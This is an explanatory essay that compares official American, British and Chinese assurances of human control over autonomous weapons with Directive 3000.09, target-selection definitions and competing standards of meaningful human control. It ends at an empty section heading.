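# Autonomous weapons: checking official assurances of human control against how the systems are built

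## What "human in the loop" means

An autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates it. Militaries have used a few kinds since the early 1980s, including guns that defend ships against incoming missiles, and advances in artificial intelligence now make a wider range practical. Officials often tell worried audiences that a human will always be "in the loop". A contributor to the magazine Providence writes that Pentagon officials at many panels and conferences have given some version of the answer "it's DoD policy that we'll always have a human in-the-loop", but that this is not Pentagon policy and never has been.

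The policy in question is Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. Horowitz (2025), who worked in the office that rewrote it, makes the same correction in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He writes that the words "human in the loop" appear nowhere in the directive and that the drafters left them out on purpose. The published text supports his account. It bans no type of autonomous weapon, though it sends some to senior officials for extra review. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require anyone to approve each attack. Both writers name one exception in American policy, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promises a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

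The directive's date matters because its text is due to be revised. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Secretary of Defense to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgment. The deadline was 3 September, but no replacement had come to light by early December 2026, so the definitions of 25 January 2023 are still the ones to use. Any change should leave a record, because the Secretary must notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

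### The functions of an attack

One problem with the phrase "human in the loop" is that it can be true of almost any attack, depending on which loop the speaker means. In an attack, someone or something has to detect an object, track it, identify it, select it as a target, approve the attack, carry out the strike and assess the result.

People and machines have long divided this work. SAGE, the network that directed American continental air defence from the late 1950s, took in reports from radars around the edge of the country and tracked aircraft by itself. According to CNAS (2021), another Washington research institute, it then showed its operators which defences were in range, and the operators ordered the attack. Later SAGE could send updates to the firing units with no person in between. So a human was in the loop for the order to attack, but not for the tracking or, eventually, the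 updates.

The Providence article gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, works out that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of space, turns on its own radar, detects the aircraft and calculates how to hit it. The human is in the loop if the loop includes the decision to release the missile at that aircraft, but not if it is only the calculation of the intercept.

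A person can be in the loop for one function and not for others. Someone who watches the radar screen is in the loop for detection and tracking, but may have no say over whether a weapon fires. Someone who confirms that an object is an enemy bomber and not an airliner is in the loop for identification, but the machine may still choose which bomber to attack. Selection means choosing a particular bomber, and approval means consenting to an attack on it. Approval may be the person's only role, after a machine has found the target, identified it and put it at the top of a list. During the strike, a person might steer the weapon or call it off, or might have no link to it. A person who only assesses the damage can prevent a second attack but not the first.

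Above all of these is the operational loop, in which a commander approves a mission and sends forces out. Horowitz argues that in this sense a human is always responsible for the use of force. He blames much of the confusion on speakers who switch between the operational loop and the tactical one, where an individual weapon attacks an individual target. An official who is thinking of the mission order can sincerely promise a human in the loop for a weapon that will pick its own targets.

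### In, on and out of the loop

In its most useful sense, "human in the loop" means that a person must approve each individual attack before the system can carry it out. With a human "on the loop", the system attacks unless a supervisor stops it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can approve or stop an individual attack once the system is activated.

The Pentagon's categories depend instead on target selection. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" ("engage" means attack). Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 version had "human operator", but the new directive's glossary defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same. The Congressional Research Service was still quoting the older wording in March 2026, which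 is a reason to take definitions from the directive rather than from summaries.

By contrast, the glossary defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one that "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

- The machine may do nearly everything else. It may acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the weapon in at the end, so long as the operator keeps control over selection.
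- A "specific target group" has to be a particular one, such as one formation of enemy tanks. A general class does not count, and neither does a model of tank. An operator who tells a weapon to attack any tank of a certain type in a certain area has not selected a target in the directive's sense, and the weapon that carries out the instruction is autonomous.

The Congressional Research Service matches the Pentagon directive's categories to the "loop" terms: semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop, supervised ones have a human on the loop, and autonomous ones have a human out of the loop. This is a fair first guide, but it can mislead in two ways. First, the directive treats supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, and its glossary entry for autonomous weapons expressly includes systems whose operators can override them. An official who says that a weapon "isn't autonomous,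 because a sailor can always stop it" is therefore using a narrower definition than the Pentagon's. Second, an operator can select targets without approving each attack on them. For example, an operator might select a whole formation of tanks at the start, and the weapon might then time each shot without further approval. That weapon would still be semi-autonomous.

Other common labels don't help much either. Tan (2026) starts from the complaint that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz told the interviewer, Schneider, that nobody knows what people mean by "fully autonomous weapons". A promise not to build fully autonomous weapons might cover every weapon that selects its own targets, or only the ones that no person supervises.

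Even the Pentagon's definitions leave out some of the machine's influence on target selection, because the directive applies to weapon systems and software that drafts a target list at headquarters may not count as one. CSIS argues that software that fuses sensor data and chooses what to strike has become part of the weapon, and that the definition should reflect this. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would similarly have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, and quotes an analyst calling that a "big change". Until a provision like this passes, a person who picks a target from a machine-written list can still count as having selected it under the directive.

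### One gun, three arrangements

A hypothetical gun on a warship defends against incoming missiles. It has its own radar and computer, and a switch with three settings. The table shows who does what at each setting.

| Function | Gun waits for consent | Gun fires unless vetoed | Gun fires alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detect, track, identify | Gun | Gun | Gun |
| Select | Gun proposes, operator chooses | Gun | Gun |
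| Approve | Operator | Nobody, but a supervisor can stop the attack | Nobody |
| Strike | Gun | Gun | Gun |
| Assess | Gun reports, operator decides whether to fire again | Gun, but a supervisor can stop further fire | Gun |
| Human's place | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |

The radar, the barrel and the ammunition are the same in every column. So is most of the software, because the computer does the same work to find a good target whether it then proposes that target to an operator or fires at it. The columns differ in whether the computer needs a signal from a person before it fires, or will accept one telling it to stop.

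The closest real weapon to this is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that the US Navy has deployed since 1980 and used in the last few years against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. Horowitz describes two settings for it, not three. Normally a person controls it directly. If more threats are coming in than a person can follow, the operator switches on an automatic mode, which engages them faster than any human could. Horowitz counts this as human judgment at two levels, because a commander authorised the use of the gun to protect the ship and an operator chose to turn on the automatic mode. That is reasonable, but neither person has approved an attack on any particular missile.

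In automatic mode, a human is on the loop if somebody is watching and can stop the gun in time, and out of it otherwise. The Pentagon seems to regard the Phalanx as supervised. Horowitz notes that it is exempt from the extra senior review because it is purely defensive, and the directive exempts ship-defence weapons only if they are "operator-supervised", meaning that operators can step in "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

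The U.S. Department of Defense directive also classifies weapons "with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes of operation" as autonomous weapon systems. A weapon qualifies for the semi-autonomous exemption only if it has no mode in which its makers intend it to work autonomously. A gun with a switch between the two modes is therefore an autonomous weapon system, even if its crew leaves the switch on "wait for consent" for twenty years. This rule is sensible because the crew can move the switch in a moment and is most likely to do so during a heavy attack.

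### The fire-and-forget missile

Missiles that home in on a target by themselves are harder to classify. In the interview with Schneider, Horowitz describes a missile that attacks enemy radars. A pilot who believes there is a legitimate radar ahead launches it. After a certain distance, the missile turns on a seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises or controls the missile after launch, and Horowitz points out that the radar could be on top of a school or a hospital. Weapons like this have been in service since the 1980s, and few people call them killer robots.

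The U.S. Department of Defense glossary classes a fire-and-forget missile as semi-autonomous if its users rely on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that the seeker, when it turns on, will have in view only the targets that the operator selected. This condition concerns how people fire the missile, so an inspector could not check it by examining the missile. A pilot who fires at a known radar when no other radar is likely to be in the seeker's view is using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the same pilot fired the same missile into an area to hit whatever radar it found there, the definitions would seem to make it autonomous, because "any radar" is a class of targets and not a specific group.

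Newer weapons widen the gap between the human decision and the strike. Horowitz describes a loitering munition, a small aircraft that carries a warhead and can circle while it searches. It flies to an area, compares what its camera sees with images of Russian tanks, and destroys the first match. As with the older missile, a trained person launches it and nobody can recall it. But that person chooses only a type of tank and a place to look, and may never know about the particular tank it hits. This weapon is autonomous by the directive's test. Some Ukrainian drones can carry on to the target by themselves if jamming cuts the pilot's link in the last kilometre. A human has still selected the target if the pilot picked out the vehicle before losing the link, but not if the drone then picks one from a library of permitted targets.

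Horowitz concludes from cases like these that people should stop talking about loops, because the term implies constant oversight that even ordinary guided missiles never had. The Providence writer would drop it too, partly because it starts from the machine's task and fits the human in afterwards. They are right that the phrase does not sort weapons reliably, but the concern behind it is clearer. For any of these weapons, one can still ask what the last person able to prevent the strike knew about the target. The AMRAAM pilot had judged a particular aircraft hostile, while whoever launched the tank-hunting munition knew only a type of vehicle and an area.

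### Statement, design and use

An assurance of human control needs to be checked against both what the system is built to do and how crews use it. "A person controls this gun" accurately describes how a crew normally uses the Phalanx, but the gun can also fire without a person's approval. "A person selects the target" can be true of the radar-hunting missile when a pilot fires it carefully, but nothing in the missile guarantees it. A check should therefore cover every mode the system has, whether any of them lacks an approval step, which mode commanders order, and which tactics crews follow.

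American policy assigns separate duties for the design and use of weapons. The armed services must design weapons that allow human judgment. The combatant commanders, who run operations, must use each weapon in keeping with its design, its testing and its approval "as autonomous or semi-autonomous", in the words of the U.S. Department of Defense. A commander who wants to use or modify a weapon in a way that would call for senior review must first get specific approval. On paper, then, a unit cannot turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one without approval, but the text of the directive cannot show whether units comply.

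A recent audit found gaps between the Pentagon's guidelines for AI and its projects' requirements, though the guidelines do not concern the approval of attacks in particular. In 2021 the Pentagon circulated a memo with six tenets for responsible AI, which among other things encourage real-time monitoring of systems. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, surveyed officials on ten AI projects and published the results on 14 October 2026. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four of the projects said that their requirements did not align with the tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Most of the projects had taken at least first steps towards following the tenets, and some were at an early stage.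 The sample was small, at ten projects out of more than 300, and not all of them were weapons.

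## Reading what an official assurance commits a state to

Before comparing an assurance with a design, a reader has to know what the state has promised. Most assurances are only a sentence or two long, and they usually reassure through a word like "control" or "fully" that listeners interpret for themselves. The remedy is to ask the same basic questions about every assurance and write down the answers.

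### Five questions

1. Who is speaking, and with what authority? A statute binds a government until the legislature changes it. A directive binds the officials under it until their superiors sign a new one. A remark on a conference panel binds nobody. Horowitz recalls a senior Air Force official who spoke of the service's commitment to "meaningful human control", a phrase that the American government has consistently opposed.
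2. Which systems does it cover? A promise about weapons may leave out the software that draws up the target list. A promise from a defence ministry doesn't cover an intelligence agency, and one about weapons in service doesn't cover prototypes.
3. Which function does the human perform? The candidates are the seven functions of an attack, from detection to assessment. "Oversight", "involvement" and "responsibility" are none of these. In June 2026 a Pentagon official, answering questions about a revised targeting doctrine, said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which leaves open whether approving a single strike is one of them.
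4. Does it describe the present or bind the future? "We have none" can be true the day before a purchase. "We are not developing any" covers today's programmes. "We will not" is a promise, though someone may have the power to withdraw it.
5. Which defined term carries the weight? Look up the term in the speaker's own documents and put the definition into the sentence in its place. If the speaker's government has no definition, the sentence can mean whatever a later official needs it to mean.

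It then helps to test the assurance on a real or likely weapon, such as the loitering munition from the previous section, which searches for a type of tank and can't be called back after launch.

### The United States: "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The American clause on "appropriate levels of human judgment" is in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). This assurance has real authority because the Deputy Secretary of Defense approved it and it applies to every part of the department, including the commands that run operations. But the department can rewrite the directive, and the President has told it to do so.

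The directive does not cover all American weapons. It excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon system. The International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School, which reviewed the text with Human Rights Watch, pointed out that it also does not cover the CIA, although the agency has been actively involved in American drone operations abroad. Horowitz adds that the directive does not limit research, prototyping or experiments. Weapons that need senior review are first reviewed only when they are about to enter formal development.

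The clause requires designers to leave room for human judgment but does not assign the human a function. The person who exercises that judgment may be an operator watching a screen or a commander who signed an order hours earlier. The Congressional Research Service explains that judgment in this sense does not require manual control of the weapon. It means broader involvement in decisions about "how, when, where, and why" to use it.

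The commitment therefore depends on what "appropriate" means. The directive's glossary defines seventeen terms, but "appropriate" is not one of them. In an August 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the American government called it "a flexible term" and explained that the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Tan cites a 2016 statement in which the American mission to the United Nations described the vagueness as deliberate. For weapons that need senior review, the reviewers decide what is appropriate. As the Providence contributor observes, the directive names the reviewers but does not define the standard they apply.

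Horowitz's examples indicate how much the drafters thought the clause would permit. In one, a commander authorises an attack in an area where the enemy has cut communications, and an operator launches a missile. The missile turns on its seeker, uses a computer vision algorithm to find a target, and destroys it. Nobody can override the missile after launch. Horowitz counts two human judgments here, one by the commander and one by the operator.

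His harder case is the collaborative combat aircraft, an uncrewed jet that the Air Force is developing to fly alongside crewed fighters. Under current plans, a human pilot oversees any use of force. Horowitz imagines a second generation that a commander sends out against enemy bombers, and that identifies them and launches missiles at them. In his view, the commander exercises the judgment by deciding to send the aircraft, and is responsible for the result. He is more cautious about an autonomous tank, which he expects would need a lot of human oversight because the ground is cluttered and the targets vary. He bases that caution on the state of the technology, not on the clause. On this reading, the tank-hunting munition is also permissible, as long as it passes senior review.

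Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani read the clause less permissively in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). They take it to mean that the people in charge of a weapon must be able to follow what it is doing, step in and overrule it if necessary. The directive partly supports this reading. It requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and it incorporates ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that show unintended behaviour. That principle is hard to reconcile with a missile that nobody can overrule.

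On the whole, though, the text favours Horowitz. The Department of Defense glossary requires an override only for supervised weapons. If a weapon cannot complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must either break off, which it can do by itself, or get more input from an operator. Even if Mako and Al-Thani are right, the clause would only require that a human be able to veto an attack, not that a human approve it first.

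An American official might promise instead that operators always select the targets. What that promise means depends on the term "specific target group", because an operator who selects a group has selected everything in it. Tan describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks, which reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones now hunt for tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator selected or selecting targets themselves. The directive does not settle this, and the official could repeat the promise under either interpretation.

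The Pentagon tried to clear up some of this confusion when it rewrote the directive. Horowitz told reporters on the day of its release that the update was meant to clarify the language and was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023), but he was still correcting the same mistakes two years later.

Horowitz attributes officials' continued use of "in the loop" partly to confusion between the operational and tactical loops, and partly to the size of the Pentagon, where senior people will sometimes say things that are not policy. The Providence contributor adds that the phrase appeals because it calms worried audiences. Officials could use it for any of these reasons without acting in bad faith. Horowitz objects to the phrase mainly because it makes the services hesitant to buy autonomous weapons. The phrase also misleads the public into believing that the policy promises a human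 in the loop.

### The United Kingdom: "fully autonomous" and "context-appropriate"

British policy sounds firmer. It states that the country "does not possess fully autonomous weapon systems and is not developing them", and promises that the operation of British weapons will "always be under human control", which it calls "an absolute guarantee" of human oversight. This wording appears in *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, a training card for the Ministry of Defence's AI project teams, produced with Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory. The card warns that claims about human involvement may be "ambiguous or misleading" unless the speaker makes clear which loop is meant.

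The first half of the claim is in the present tense, so Britain could start a programme next year without breaking it. The second half covers the future, but "operation" under "human control" could mean that a person approves each attack or only orders the mission. The rest depends on what "fully autonomous" means.

For about a decade, British military doctrine called a system "autonomous" only if it could understand higher-level intent and direction. A machine told to keep a convoy safe, for example, would have to grasp what its commander wanted and work out how to achieve it. Anything less was "automated". Under this definition, the assurance meant that Britain had no weapon that understood what its commander was trying to achieve, and was not developing one. That was true, but it would have been just as true of every other country. The Phalanx gun, which both the Royal Navy and the US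 Navy carry, is an autonomous weapon system by the Pentagon's definition but fell far short of the old British one.

In its April 2018 report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence objected that the definition was clearly out of step with those of most other governments. It argued that this limited Britain's part in the international debate and asked the government to bring the definition into line by the end of the year. The definition lasted until 2022. British members of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on these weapons, welcomed its removal. In UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, they called it "sci-fi-esque" and complained that it had drawn attention away from weapons close to production.

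The policy that replaced it, released with the Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy, treats as unacceptable any system that identifies, selects and attacks targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This is an improvement because it specifies functions in the attack and applies to machines that engineers can build now. But "involvement" can be slight, and the policy gives no way to tell what suits a context. The campaigners wrote that the phrase "could mean almost anything" and that the military was in effect telling the public "leave it to us".

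They also listed what they had hoped to find in the policy but did not. The policy sets no limit on how long an autonomous weapon may operate or over what area. It does not require anyone to understand the weapon's target profile (the pattern of sensor readings that will trigger an attack) or what else might match that pattern by mistake. UNA-UK points out that the policy also leaves open whether a machine may identify people and fire on them automatically.

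A second Lords committee, set up to study AI in weapon systems, published its report in December 2023. *Proceed with Caution* noted that the government had no working definition of an autonomous weapon system and called on it to adopt one. The old definition was gone, but officials still relied on the term. The claim to have no "fully autonomous" weapons had been trivially true under the old definition, but without a definition, nobody outside the ministry could tell what would make it false.

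In late May 2026 the Financial Times reported that British officials were thinking of letting machines choose targets. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) described this as lifting "requirements that humans should always choose targets", and quoted an official who said that Britain's adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". A fuller account from the Greek news site in.gr, *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), reports that Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that it must be possible to take the human out of the process when necessary. He also maintained that this was consistent with government policy and that Britain would keep to strict rules.

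According to Info7's *Evalúa Reino Unido usar armas sin intervención humana*, a Mexican report, Carns made his remarks at a forum on military drones in Riga. He said that human oversight should be the norm, and that some British missiles can already head for a target, identify it and attack it with little human involvement. Info7 also reports that Britain had recently told a United Nations body that it had no autonomous weapons operating outside human oversight and no plans to develop any.

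Carns was probably right that his remarks fitted the 2022 policy, which requires human involvement that suits the context. Semafor's summary is based on a requirement that humans always choose the targets, which the policy does not contain. A minister can argue that when the enemy is jamming every radio link, the appropriate involvement is a commander's decision to launch. His remarks are consistent with the promise of constant human control only if that decision counts as control, much as Horowitz counts it as judgment. If it does, Britain could field the tank-hunting munition without changing its assurance.

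A remark at a conference is not policy, and by October Britain had a new government. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, write that it has "doubled down on its ambitions for AI". Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, raises the practical difficulty that the Ministry of Defence fails to record civilian harm. Without such a record, outsiders cannot use the results of attacks to check how well human control is working.

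### China: the five characteristics

China's assurance takes the form of a definition. In 2018 it gave the Group of Governmental Experts, the body that discusses autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a paper with five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon. A Chinese working paper of 2022 then divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones, and used the same five characteristics to mark out the unacceptable kind:

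- The weapon is lethal.
- No human intervenes in or controls any part of its task, from start to finish.
- Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances or targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and extends its own abilities beyond what humans expect.

The only sensible reading of the paper is that a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable. If any one were enough, every rifle would be unacceptable because it is lethal. However, the paper does not explicitly say that all five are required, and it presents the list as open to additions.

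A designer can therefore keep a weapon out of the unacceptable class by removing one of the five features. An off switch is enough, and so is software that can tell a tank from a bus, or software that stops learning before the weapon leaves the factory. A military is unlikely to want a weapon with all five, because it would attack anything, its own side could not stop it, and nobody could predict what it would do. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so a ban on this class of weapon would require China, or any other state, to give up almost nothing.

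The definition of "acceptable" weapons is more demanding. These may be highly autonomous, but they must always stay under human control, humans must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with the law of war. A Phalanx in automatic mode would probably qualify if its crew were watching and could stop it. The tank-hunting munition would not, because nobody can recall it. But it isn't "unacceptable" either, since it attacks only one type of target and learns nothing in flight. Many of the weapons that worry people most also meet neither definition.

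The paper also has less authority than the American directive. It is a negotiating position on rules that other states might accept. It is not meant to regulate Chinese programmes, and it does not limit development. When China's delegation backed a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons in April 2018, it specified that the ban would cover their use but not their development.

In November 2026 the parties to the CCW agreed to "elaborate" an accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*. If the accord adopted China's five characteristics as its definition, states could announce a prohibition without giving up any weapon they have or plan to buy.

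### The three assurances compared

| State | Words that carry the weight | Scope | What remains allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Pentagon weapon systems, but not CIA weapons, cyber capabilities, mines or early research | Any type of autonomous weapon that passes the required reviews, with no approval step for each attack |
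| United Kingdom | No "fully autonomous" weapons; "context-appropriate human involvement" | British weapons now in service or development, and a general statement of what would be unacceptable | Weapons that choose their own targets, if the ministry considers a human decision at an earlier point appropriate |
| China | A weapon is "unacceptable" if it has all five characteristics | A proposal for international rules, not a limit on Chinese programmes | Development of any autonomous weapon, and use of any that lacks even one characteristic |

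None of the three states promises that a person will approve each attack. The American text comes closest to a working rule, because it requires named officials to check something before a weapon goes into service. The British assurance is the broadest and the hardest to interpret precisely. China's is precise, but almost no existing weapon fits its description.

### Honest flexibility or misleading comfort

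The case for loose wording is that a strict formula would misdescribe weapons a government already has, so a vague one is more truthful. If Britain or the United States promised that a person would approve every attack, their warship crews could never switch the Phalanx to automatic. Mako and Al-Thani, setting out the American position for the Lieber Institute, suggest that a defence against drones may need less human input at the moment of firing than a loitering munition over a city. Horowitz objects to "meaningful human control" as well as to talk of loops, since many ordinary guided missiles would not meet either standard.

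That seems right as far as it goes, and it is a good reason not to write a single level of human involvement into policy. The International Human Rights Clinic has a different complaint, that neither version of the American directive makes clear what an appropriate level of judgment is, and UNA-UK makes the same complaint about the British phrase. Unless someone can describe an inappropriate level, nobody outside the ministry can show that a weapon has breached the standard. And if a commander's decision to launch is always enough, it is hard to see what the American clause adds to the existing law of war. Horowitz comes close to conceding this when he describes the directive's requirements as things that every weapon must satisfy anyway, though he means to reassure the services that the burden is light.

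However, flexible wording can still commit a state to something specific. The limits that the British campaigners asked for, on time, area and target profile, would vary by weapon, but an inspector could still check them. The American directive already contains the first two in some form. Before formal development, senior reviewers must verify that a weapon is designed to complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. So the need for flexibility does not explain why the British policy has no such limits.

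The charge of misleading the public therefore applies to the three states in different ways. For the United States, it applies mostly to the speakers, who promise more than is in the published clause. For Britain, it applies to the policy itself, which attaches words like "always" and "absolute guarantee" to terms the government has not defined. China's definition is clear to anyone who reads it, but "China supports a ban" gives a quite different impression from the five characteristics.

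It is fair to ask an official who defends loose wording as honest to name a weapon that the armed forces might want but the wording would forbid. Horowitz partly answers this for the United States by saying that a weapon would fail its review if nobody could use it lawfully. British ministers have no definition they could use to work out an answer.

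## Choosing a standard of human control to test it against

Checking an assurance of human control requires choosing a standard, because the same weapon can meet one standard and fail another. Diplomats, lawyers and campaigners have argued for more than a decade about which standard should apply.

An example makes the standards easier to compare. Suppose a brigade sends the tank-hunting loitering munition from the earlier sections to a valley ten kilometres long and five wide. The munition searches for up to thirty minutes and disarms itself if it finds no tank of the right type. Nobody can recall it or view its sensor feed. The brigade knows the place and time of any attack only to within fifty square kilometres and half an hour.

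This munition plainly does not meet a promise to keep a human in the loop for every attack, and a subtler theory of control would not change that. The other standards matter because most assurances are vaguer.

### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British disarmament group, began calling for "meaningful human control" in 2013. Under this standard, people must understand, limit and answer for each use of force. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes described it in more detail in a briefing paper that Article 36 published for a UN meeting of experts in April 2016. They called for technology that is predictable, reliable and understandable, accurate information for the user about the weapon and its surroundings, a chance for people to act in time, and someone who is accountable for the result.

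Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) explain in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that the idea of human control moved the debate from technology and definitions to the part people play in using force. That shift is partly why the idea caught on among diplomats. Boulanin and colleagues also expected requirements for human control to last longer than a definition tied to a particular technology.

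The brigade could meet much of what Roff and Moyes demand. It could test how often the camera mistakes a lorry for a tank, study recent photographs of the valley, and name the commander who will answer for the strike. The chance to act in time is harder to provide, because nobody can intervene after launch. The munition meets the standard only if a decision made up to thirty minutes before the strike is timely enough, and supporters of the standard could reasonably disagree about that. "Meaningful" is as open to interpretation as "appropriate" is in the American directive.

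Even the campaigners' position would not clearly rule out the munition. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the Stop Killer Robots coalition wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the others. A well-tested munition that hunts tanks might face only restrictions. Launching a munition that learned new targets in flight, or one that nobody had tested against farm machinery, would be a much clearer breach.

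### Judgment and command

American officials reject "control" and ask for "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead. The best argument for their choice is that someone can control a weapon without thinking about how it is used. An operator who approves every strike a machine recommends, several a minute, without looking at any of them has control in an obvious sense, because he could stop the weapon at any time, but he is hardly exercising judgment. A commander who spends a morning studying the target area before launching a munition has exercised a good deal of judgment, even though she gives up control at launch.

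This is a fair point about what matters, but it makes the standard harder to check. An engineer can check whether a weapon has an approval step or an abort command, but outsiders can assess a commander's judgment only through whatever records the commander keeps. The Pentagon's own reviewers also decide what is appropriate, so the munition would breach the American standard only if they found that it did.

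A newer proposal, "meaningful human command", goes further in the same direction and centres on the commander's orders. Kate Devitt, who has developed one version, borrows an idea from medicine, where patients can write advance directives that tell doctors what to do if the patient can no longer decide. Devitt suggests that commanders write "advance control directives", which would settle beforehand what a machine may do when events move too fast, or too slowly, for a person to follow.

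The munition would meet this standard if the commander had thought through the likely situations and the munition followed her instructions. It would fail if nobody had considered, say, a tank parked beside a clinic. The analogy with medicine is imperfect because doctors can use their own judgment when a patient's directive doesn't fit the case, whereas the munition can only follow its instructions.

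### The ICRC and SIPRI scheme

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) took a more practical approach in 2020. Their joint study starts from the fact that the surroundings trigger an autonomous weapon, so its user does not know or choose the exact target, time or place. Boulanin and colleagues then list measures that reduce this uncertainty or make up for it. They sort them into three groups:

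- Limits on the weapon. These cover its task, the types of target it may attack, how long and over what area it operates, and the effects it can have. They also include ways to deactivate it or make it fail safely.
- Limits on the surroundings. The user might send the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keep civilians out while it operates.
- Human-machine interaction. The user can supervise the weapon and step in where necessary.

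The legal test is whether the user can be reasonably certain about the effects of an attack and can limit them as the law requires. The study adds that ethics may require more, especially for weapons that target people.

The munition does well on the first group of measures, because it has limits on target type, time and area, and a way to disarm itself. It has nothing from the third group, so whether it passes depends almost entirely on the valley. The brigade can be reasonably certain what the munition will hit if the valley is a deserted stretch of the front line, but not if farmers still work there and the camera sometimes confuses a combine harvester with a tank. In that case, somebody ought to be watching. A strict reader might fail the munition in either case, because the study calls for a combination of all three types of measure. But the study calls for intervention only "where necessary",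 and it accepts that the need for some measures depends on the context.

This scheme is easier to use than the others because an investigator can look for each measure in a requirement, a test report or an order. "Reasonable certainty" is still a matter of opinion, but people can argue about it using evidence about a particular weapon in a particular place.

The ICRC (2026) has since recommended stricter rules in an August working paper. They would ban autonomous weapons that people design or use to target humans directly, and restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature". These are objects that are military in themselves, such as tanks, rather than a house that soldiers happen to be using. The tank hunter would satisfy both rules, but a version that hunted soldiers would be banned, however small the valley and however closely somebody watched it.

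### Whether practice lowers the standard

These standards all describe what people ought to do. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that militaries also set a standard through what they build and use. Bode (2025) restates the argument in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, drawing on their joint studies of air defence systems in 2021 and loitering munitions in 2023. States commit to human control in declarations and lists of principles but leave its meaning unclear, so that meaning comes from the weapons they already use. If crews operate a weapon for decades and their governments treat that as normal, the operators' role comes to seem like enough human control.

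Bode's oldest example is air defence. SIPRI has estimated that 89 states operate such systems. Designers began to automate them in the 1960s because low-flying anti-ship missiles left crews too little time to react. As the machines took over more tasks, operators became supervisors who often have only a couple of seconds to decide and may not understand what the system is doing. Bode counts these problems among the factors in the shooting down of three airliners and in two friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. She concludes that states that choose such systems appear to accept a smaller role for humans in particular attacks.

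It can be hard to tell what role a loitering munition leaves to its operator. Bode describes the Kargu-2, a small attack drone from the Turkish company STM. In 2021 a panel of UN experts reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used it to attack militias in March 2020 without human supervision. STM disagreed and said that an operator fully performs the drone's missions. But before the panel's report came out, STM had advertised the drone as having "both autonomous and manual modes".

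The argument is convincing for weapons like the Phalanx, whose automatic mode navies treat as ordinary. Whether that acceptance extends to a munition that searches for tanks over farmland is less clear. A navy might also use an automatic gun to avoid losing the ship, without thinking that the crew has enough control. Bode says that such norms are often implicit and that states seldom discuss them in public, which makes it hard to tell whether states find a practice acceptable or only necessary.

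The Kargu-2 case also seems to count against her a little. If autonomous attacks had become acceptable, STM would have had less reason to insist that an operator does everything. A standard still has some force if a company wants to be seen to meet it, even if nobody can confirm that its drones do.

### Control before launch

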